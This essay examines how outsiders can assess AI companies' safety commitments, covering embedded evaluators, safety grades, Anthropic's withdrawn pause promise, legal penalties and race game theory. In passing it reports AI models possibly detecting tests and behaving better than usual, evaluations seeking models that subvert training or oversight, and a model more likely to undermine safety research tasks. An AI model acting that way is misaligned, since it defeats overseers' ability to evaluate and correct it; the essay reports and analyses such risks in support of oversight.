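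The company that writes a safety framework usually also decides whether its model has reached one of the framework's danger levels. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives an example from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They know the work better than anyone outside, but they were judging their employer's product, and 16 opinions are a thin basis for a judgment about catastrophic risk.

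OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* states that these tests supplement those the company runs under its own framework. The outside testers can embarrass OpenAI, but they cannot rule that a model has reached the "High" level. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group cannot insist on that ruling either, because OpenAI's leadership can override it. In July, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove this override power.

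Outside testers have also tended to arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for months, and the model may detect the test and behave better than usual. Some risks also depend on the company rather than the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. Apollo, which tests models for deception, sells its services in this field and has an interest in closer access, but the same argument would apply to any late inspection, such as a forest audit done only after the felling, when the auditor can no longer see how the company cut the trees.

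### The terms that evaluators accepted

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
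|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Scope | METR's own assessments of risk at the company | A task agreed with each assessor |
| Access | Six people, with nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Limited to the agreed task |
| Redaction | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
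| Delay | METR published an assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Independence | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company | Protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |

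The OpenAI tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert training or oversight, whether their own or their successors'. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Both tasks address serious questions, but a company that sets the subject and the dates can keep an assessor away from its weakest area. The evidence from Mexican forests also suggests one reason to worry about inspections that managers can anticipate.

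Anthropic pledged in September to give evaluators access like an employee's, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to set up the programme, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires an outside auditor but does not say that the auditor must have an employee's access. A careless lab could have made Altman's September statement as easily as a careful lab, so the terms that followed two months later are much better evidence.

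METR is on both lists, so outsiders will be able to compare what it can learn and publish at each company. If its reports on OpenAI have more gaps than its reports on Anthropic, the most likely reason will be a difference in terms.

### What a right to publish is worth

An evaluator's right to publish matters more than the number of desks it is given. Suppose an evaluator would find a serious problem at 20% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones. A careful lab is then twice as likely as a careless one to get a clean report, so an outsider who thought a lab was 40% likely to be careful should move to 57% after seeing one. But if labs can secretly suppress bad reports, every report that appears is clean. The outsider cannot tell whether a lab without a report suppressed one or never commissioned one, and a clean report is weaker evidence the more labs invite evaluators on those terms.

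The power to delay a report is a weaker version of the same thing. A lab that expects a bad report can ask the evaluator to hold it until customers have adopted the model. The request does little harm if the evaluator can announce when it finished its work and how long the lab asked it to wait.

One test case for redaction is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and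 that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together.

Anthropic's reason is believable. But a company that feared a race and a company that wanted only to stay ahead would both want to keep such details from competitors, so the redactions reveal little about which kind of company Anthropic is. They do limit what outsiders can do with the report, because a reader cannot check how METR weighed ambiguous evidence and has to trust its judgment. Readers know they have to do this only because METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions.

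Anthropic has other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish, and it pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator paid by the company it reviews can lose money by criticizing it. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year and expects to keep the contract for five more years, but believes a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping it to 50%. Writing that report would reduce its expected revenue by $5 million. If a common fund paid evaluators and assigned them to companies, the company under review could not take the work away.

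Timber auditors face the same temptation, but they have a published standard to apply, and a forest that fails an audit can lose its certificate. Stanciuc notes that no standards yet exist for evaluating AI companies. METR decides for itself which risks are acceptable, and if it thinks a risk is unacceptable, it can only say so. Without standards, a good evaluator is free to investigate whatever looks dangerous, which a checklist would discourage, but a company can also hire someone less demanding and describe the result as an independent evaluation.

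Embedded evaluators could work mainly as a signal, as the FSC label may have done in Mexico. A careless lab has more problems for METR to find, so Anthropic's terms are fairly good evidence that it is careful, at least while the access lasts. It will take more than a few months of reports to show whether evaluators also make a lab safer.

### Grades from an outsider with no access

The Future of Life Institute's index has nearly the opposite strengths. The institute writes one standard, applies it to every company and takes no instructions from any of them, but it has to rely on public documents and whatever companies choose to tell it. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The scores use the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

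| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but taking part in the survey is also one of the indicators, so answering raises a company's score. A company that does good work without publicizing it will score badly, as in the study of the 2023 White House commitments.

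The institute's own views also affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised, but a company could reasonably refuse to sign and still test its models carefully. The seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only averages, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. These choices matter little for the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and Mistral (0.33), but they could easily reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart.

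The absolute grades are more useful than the ranking. The best company got a C+, and no company did better than a D+ on preparing for the most extreme risks. Reluctance to answer surveys is unlikely to explain that finding, since the leading five companies had ample opportunity to describe their plans.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

A reader who distrusts both the company and the evaluator might prefer to repeat the tests. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Solaiman led the work on OpenAI's GPT-2 report in 2019. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

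*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the system card's strongest benchmark results. Simula's researchers reviewed the documentation without testing the models. Some of the headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, private evaluation methods, very large computing budgets, or settings customers cannot use.

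Similar practices are common at OpenAI and Google, and Simula found Anthropic more open than either about how its models compare with competitors'. Anthropic also disclosed more about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions, inflating its score. But it had stopped publishing some of the contamination details included in its earlier system cards.

Outsiders should be most sceptical of results that make the company look good and that nobody else can check. High scores on coding or reasoning tests help to sell a model, so a careless lab would publish them too. An unflattering result deserves more trust, even if nobody can repeat it, because a company gains nothing by inventing one. Anthropic's system card reported that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks.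 Simula's researchers complained that this finding was given little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contained comparable setbacks. Publishing the result counts only modestly in Anthropic's favour, because the institute could have reported it anyway.

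## Working out what breaking the promise would cost

An outside evaluator may discover that a company has broken a safety promise, but the discovery deters nobody if the company loses little by it. A careless lab will compare what it would gain by breaking the promise with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance that someone can prove the breach × what the company would then lose.

Suppose releasing a model early would earn the lab an extra $200 million, and a proven breach would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost customers. If outsiders could prove the breach 30% of the time, the expected penalty is $300 million and the lab keeps its promise. If vague wording cuts that chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $100 million and the lab releases the model early. If the lab has the right to rewrite the promise, it can change the text before the release, so there is no breach to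 prove. It might then lose only $100 million from bad press instead of $1 billion.

### Reading a promise for its exits

Companies leave themselves ways out of a promise in four places: the terms that trigger it, the measurement, the power to refuse a release, and the right to amend it. The table gives two invented wordings of the same promise.

| | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | If a model poses unacceptable risk | If a model completes more than 20 of the 100 tasks in a fixed test |
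| Who measures | As our internal assessment determines | As measured by an outside evaluator named in this policy |
| What follows | We will take appropriate steps, which may include a delay | We will not sell the model, or let more than 50 staff use it, until the evaluator has spent 200 hours failing to break its safeguards |
| Who can say no | Leadership will review the findings | The chief safety officer can stop a release, and only the board can overrule her, with published reasons |
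| Amendment | We may update this policy as our understanding evolves | We will give a year's notice before weakening this policy, and the old wording will still cover any model already in training |

A company with the weak policy could release a model that completed 60 of the tasks, and nobody could show that it had broken its word. One loophole is often enough to let a company escape a promise, so even an independent test does little if the company can change the threshold when the result comes in. The notice period matters because, at about the time its model reaches the threshold, a company learns how much it would lose by keeping its promise. If it can amend the promise that same week, the promise binds it only when it would lose little by keeping it.

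The strong wording can also go wrong, because 20 tasks may be the wrong number and the rule could then stop a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. A careful lab therefore has honest reasons to want some flexibility, but it can reserve the right to add precautions immediately and still give notice before removing any.

Both kinds of wording appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they already are, including filters no weaker than its first generation. Because that baseline is fixed, a tester with access to both could compare new filters with old ones. One threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective training resources by 9 in a year, the pace has doubled when the figure reaches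 about 81. The number is definite, but Anthropic holds most of the data and also has to judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of this policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. That commitment lasted until 24 February 2026.

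The old promise left Anthropic ways out too. Anthropic defined the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so the promise was least definite for the most dangerous models. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing its consent.

| | Before 24 February 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Judge whether the benefits of its models justify their risks |
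| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | No general promise to pause; safeguards recommended for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Future safeguards | Requirements attached to each level | Published goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Occasional reports, such as one on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

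Anthropic also promised to follow the stricter recommendations in cases where it can be confident that rivals are doing the same.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons on the day of the change. Its test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly. The highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". The policy adds that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

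The ambiguity is a weak reason for dropping a pause. A rule can state what happens in doubtful cases, and Anthropic reported that it had already been applying the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The impossibility of the top safeguards is a better reason for rewriting the policy, but a company can keep a promise to pause until safeguards exist, even if that takes years. The remaining reason is that stopping alone would hurt Anthropic's business and, if its argument about rivals is right, make everyone less safe. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

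Anthropic also described an alternative it had rejected, defining the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply. A careless lab would probably have preferred this, because the promise to pause would have stayed on paper and few outsiders would have noticed. Suppose 50% of careful labs and 90% of careless ones would loosen such a promise once keeping it looked expensive. An outsider who thought it 40% likely that Anthropic was careful should lower that estimate to 27% after seeing it loosen the promise. If 60% of the careful labs that loosen a promise do so openly, and only 30% of the careless ones, the open announcement raises the estimate to 43%. The percentages are guesses, but they show why it matters whether a lab loosens its promise openly.

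Critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers outside the company believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, and many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but little that would interfere with its business. Anthropic did not strictly break the policy, which allowed amendment, and the company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". But outsiders who relied on the promise were trusting Anthropic not to amend it when keeping it started to hurt the company. The same doubt now applies to every other promise in the policy, which Anthropic revised four more times between April and July 2026.

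### What the change cost Anthropic

No court or regulator penalized Anthropic for dropping the promise, and its business kept growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. He found this growth disappointing but blamed unpopular models, strong competition and Anthropic's data storage rules, not the policy.

The most prominent criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it raced to build AI that improves itself, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin,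 2026) reports that the Center cited the dropped commitments to pause. The first signatories included safety researchers, critics of AI hype and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic announced the February change on its website and explained it at length, but the word "pause" doesn't appear in the announcement, so a reader who didn't know the old policy could have missed what had been removed.

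Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its testing and the Responsible Scaling Policy. The reply is consistent with the facts, since a company can have stronger safeguards than all its rivals and still lack adequate ones. It shows that Anthropic was still gaining some credibility from the policy seven months after removing its strictest promise.

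Anthropic's main defence against the charge of racing is that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, addressed this kind of defence the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argued that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building the technology more safely than others must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, though he did not claim to know whether building it is right. His test is useful because outsiders can see some of what a company does to bring about joint restraint, such as which laws it supports.

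Breaking the promise did not put investors off. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever. Both work for the Center for AI Safety, so they had no reason to flatter the company. Nobody can know what the shares would have fetched if Anthropic had kept its promise, and some investors may have paid more because breaking it made a pause less likely.

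On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. This is a reason not to treat the February revision as proof that Anthropic would never pause. But, as with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own staff may still use the models, and the company can end the pause whenever it likes.

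### Why a good record predicts less than it seems

If the law does not punish a broken promise, the main deterrent is the damage to the company's reputation. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this kind of deterrent. An informed sender repeatedly advises a receiver, who does not know whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. An enemy that lies at once is soon found out, so it does better to build trust by telling the truth while little is at stake, then lie when a lie is worth most.

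Suppose a careless lab's reputation is worth $300 million to it. Each small promise, such as publishing a report on time, costs $5 million to keep, so the lab keeps ten of them for $50 million. Then it has a model that would earn an extra $1 billion if released without the promised safeguards. It releases the model without them, because its reputation is worth less than the extra $1 billion.

Real labs are less calculating. Suppose careful labs keep each small promise 99% of the time and careless ones 95%. A careful lab is then about 1.5 times as likely as a careless one to keep ten out of ten, so a perfect record raises an outsider's estimate that a lab is careful from 40% to only 50%. If careful labs would keep the large promise 90% of the time and careless ones 10%, that record raises the estimated chance that this lab keeps it from 42% to only 50%.

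A broken small promise is much more informative than a kept one. In this example, careless labs break small promises five times as often as careful labs, so a single broken promise lowers the estimated probability that a lab is careful from 40% to 12%.

A company's reputation also protects outsiders only while the company expects to need it. In Sobel's model, the enemy has no reason to be honest in the last round. A lab that believed its next AI system would decide the whole competition would be in a similar position, since losing trust would matter little afterwards.

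Anthropic's history fits part of this pattern. It kept the promise attached to ASL-3, at what it called reasonable cost, but before it reached the expensive levels it withdrew its promise to pause. Unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, who profits by being believed when it matters most, Anthropic gave up that advantage by announcing beforehand that it would not be bound. The more serious lesson is that Anthropic's success with ASL-3 showed it would pay for affordable safeguards, and outsiders who took this as evidence about unaffordable ones inferred too much.

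### What the law can punish

Several laws, and the rules of Anthropic's own corporate structure, add penalties that do not depend on reputation.

| Source of the penalty | What can bring it on | Who can act | Most it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking the company's own published framework, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or failing to report serious incidents | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
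| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, or refusing information or access | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrictions on selling the model |
| US securities law | A materially false or misleading statement in a share prospectus | Buyers of the shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price; prison for wilful falsehood |
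| Delaware law on public benefit corporations | Directors' failure to balance profit against the company's stated public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Mainly a court order |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Conduct that the trustees object to | The trustees | Directors lose their seats |

#### California's SB 53

Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. But it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore punishes secretly ignoring a promise much more readily than openly weakening it.

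The cost of breaking a promise also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and writes that the Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory requirements but is not designed to be comprehensive. A reader who wants to know what California can enforce has to read the framework. Promises that appear only in the scaling policy are harder to enforce, although a false claim to be following them could still be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

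The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Being fined could still hurt a company more than the fine itself, because it would follow a public lawsuit in which the state produced evidence that customers and investors would read. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which raises the chance that someone can prove a breach. That chance mattered as much as the size of the loss in the opening example.

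#### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand documents, test the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The largest fine would equal about 11 days of worldwide revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $67 billion, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that is $2 billion.

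The act punishes breaches of its own duties, not broken voluntary promises as such. For the most capable models, those duties include assessing and reducing serious risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to base their decisions to go ahead with a model on whether its serious risks are acceptable. That is the nearest thing in law to the promise Anthropic dropped. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, a loophole also found in weakly worded promises, although the Commission can challenge the company's judgment.

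The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It may therefore do little to constrain a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of models.

#### Statements to investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the filing without proving that the company intended to deceive them. If the shares that raised $81 billion lost a tenth of their value because a statement about safety turned out to have been false, the claims could reach about $8 billion, thousands of times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

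Securities law covers statements that were untrue or misleading when the company wrote them. A company that honestly describes its safety plans and changes them a year later has not misled the people who bought shares at the offering. The law is therefore a strong check on whether a company means what it writes, but a weak check on whether it will stick to its plans.

It also encourages companies to warn instead of promise. Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that its models could develop so quickly that it would be unable to put adequate safety measures in place. If that happened, shareholders who sued would have to explain why they had bought shares after reading the warning. Anthropic also warns that the entire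 insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

People who own no shares get little from any of this. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. Without its own penalty for false statements, such a document would be no more credible than a safety framework.

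Outsiders can still learn something by comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and indicated that it would not slow its development alone. He is a frequent critic of the company, but the contrast with its public statements is worth noticing because only the filing exposes it to claims worth billions. The contrast can also mislead. A month later Anthropic held back new models from general release, so its lawyers may have promised less than its managers were willing to do.

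#### Who can overrule the managers

No written promise can cover every case. Oliver Hart, one of the economists who signed the statement against Anthropic, shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for his work on contracts, which showed that when a contract doesn't cover a case, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. For an AI company, that means asking who can remove the people in charge.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders, and not the people a dangerous model might hurt, can sue over that balance. In a listed company, shareholders need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. Delaware's courts also give directors wide latitude in weighing the three.

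The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power because it can remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But trustees have no say over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They cannot veto a release. They can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but a model could be on sale long before that process ended.

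Empty seats weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust controlled four of the seven seats, but the trustees had left one of the four vacant and so had given up their majority. The remaining six directors could split three against three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

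The seven founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other questions, and they keep that vote no matter how much of their other stock they give away. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this control ends once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The structure therefore does much more to protect Anthropic's managers from shareholders who want faster profits than to protect the public from the managers.

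Setting up the trust is some evidence of care, because its trustees could one day remove the chief executive, and a careless founder would dislike that more than a careful one. However, the trust did not prevent the February revision. Sam Altman's quick return to OpenAI after its board dismissed him also suggests that formal power may not be enough. Until trustees have used their power against the wishes of management and the decision has stood, outsiders can only guess how strong that power is.

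### When companies follow through

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied companies' promises to police themselves in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). The US Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and promised to prevent more. Short and Toffel used 1993–2003 data on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to see which plants later complied better.

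Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can use a company's own sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement.

The result about threats is surprising given the result about surveillance. Short and Toffel argue that an explicit threat can undermine a company's own motives for complying. Selection could also produce this pattern, because companies that volunteer without pressure are more likely to have been sincere already, while a threat also brings in reluctant ones. Under either explanation, a promise a company makes under threat from a regulator deserves less trust than one it makes unprompted, unless someone keeps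 monitoring the company afterwards.

The finding about poor records matches the worked example, in which outsiders learned more from one broken promise than from ten kept ones. It also suggests that governments should be slowest to accept voluntary commitments from the companies that most need to improve.

AI regulators have little like the inspections and emissions records that let the plants' regulators see when a company had fallen short. SB 53 requires companies to report to the state but does not create inspectors to visit them. The Commission's power to test models is closer to what Short and Toffel found effective, and it also covers competitors, but it had existed for only four months by December 2026.

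## Judging promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals had not made the same promise. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A lab can still promise to hold back if others do. Such a promise may be sincere, since stopping alone can ruin a company and protect nobody, but it is also easy for a careless lab to make.

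### Two labs in a race

Suppose two labs each choose between holding back a more dangerous generation of models and racing to build it. The table shows one lab's payoff, in millions of dollars, for each combination of choices. The last two columns subtract the expected harm, which a careful lab counts as 75 if one lab races and 90 if both do, while a careless lab counts only a third of that, 25 and 30.

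| This lab | Its rival | Revenue | Value to a careful lab | Value to a careless lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Races | Holds back | 140 | 65 | 115 |
| Races | Races | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Holds back | Races | 20 | −55 | −5 |

Both kinds of lab prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but neither will hold back while its rival races. Two careful labs can therefore end up racing, although each would gain 70 if both stopped.

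Careful and careless labs would choose differently only when the rival holds back. In that case, a careful lab does better by holding back too (a payoff of 80 against 65), so it is telling the truth if it says "we would stop if they did". A careless lab does better by racing (115 against 80), so it would make the same promise and then break it.

An outsider who sees both labs racing cannot tell whether they are careful or careless, because both kinds race when their rival does. Racing also doesn't show that a lab thinks the danger is small, since the careful lab races while counting the harm as 90. The outsider can infer only that the lab does not think its own racing adds much to the harm from its rival's. In this example, a lab would stop alone only if it thought its own racing added more than 80, and the careful lab thinks it adds 15. A lab that kept racing after its rival had visibly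 stopped would give much stronger evidence of carelessness.

### What the promise costs

Suppose a careless lab promises to hold back if its rival does, and a court would enforce the promise. Keeping it would cost the lab $35 million, the difference between $115 million and $80 million. If the rival has a 2% chance of holding back, the promise's expected cost is only $0.7 million, and almost any gain in reputation would make the promise worth giving. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $17.5 million.

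Outsiders also cannot check some conditions. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic may well do so, but only its managers can know when they have come to believe that.

A lab can make its promise informative by helping to bring about the condition it depends on. In the example, a law that makes both labs hold back is worth $70 million to a careful lab and $10 million to a careless one. If a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of such a law by 20 percentage points, the campaign is worth $14 million to the careful lab and $2 million to the careless one, so only the careful lab would spend $5 million on it. Lobbying no longer distinguishes the two labs if the law favours the lab that lobbies for it. If the law let the careless lab earn $120 million instead of $80 million, the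 campaign would be worth $10 million to it, and it would lobby too.

A lab can also bind itself first and hope that its rival follows. The careful lab gets 80 if the rival follows and −55 if it does not, compared with 10 from a joint race. Going first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above 48%. The careless lab would need a chance above 88%, because it loses little in a joint race. Going first is good evidence of care when the chance that the rival follows is between 48% and 88%.

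If the labs meet repeatedly, each can threaten to resume racing when the other cheats. A careless lab that cheats gains 35 in that round and loses 10 in every later round, so cheating is a mistake only if the lab cares about at least four later rounds. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the gain is 70 and the lab must care about more than seven later rounds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that slow detection makes cheating more attractive, using a fuller model in which a firm's internal abilities become visible only when it deploys them. The longer a firm waits to deploy, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. A pact to slow down therefore needs someone who can see unreleased models, such as the embedded evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI.

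### Why a rival may not believe a true warning

A lab might try to stop the race by showing its rival evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains why this can fail. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

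A rival is suspicious of a lab's warnings because the lab gains whenever its competitor slows down, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the danger is real in 20 of 100 cases. The lab warns in all 20, and in half of the other 80 it exaggerates ambiguous results into a warning. The rival receives 20 true warnings and 40 exaggerated ones, so it should give any single warning a one-in-three chance of being true. A rival that will start a safety project only when the danger is more likely than not will ignore all 60.

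The paper finds that disclosing evidence selectively, to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust further. A lab that runs 40 tests and sends its rival the three most alarming results may be trying to convey a real danger, but the rival will wonder about the other 37. The paper's remedy is for the rival to be nearly able to verify the evidence itself. If the rival could repeat the tests and expose three quarters of the exaggerations, it would be left with 20 true warnings and 10 false ones, and would act.

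The paper's other main result is what it calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. In this trap, the labs keep their risk thresholds too high to prompt action because they fear losing their position in the race, so even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together.

Two labs can each put off a safety project that both would start if they acted together. Suppose the project costs a lab 10 and prevents a disaster that would cost it 100. With no competitor, the lab should start once the risk of disaster passes 10%. If starting would also let a rival overtake it, at a further cost of 30, the lab should wait until the risk passes 40%. Now suppose both labs see evidence that the risk is 25%. If they started together, neither would lose its place, and the project would be worthwhile for both. But each sees the other carry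 on without the project, so both keep the 40% threshold and neither starts.

Labs that write their own thresholds may feel similar pressure. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

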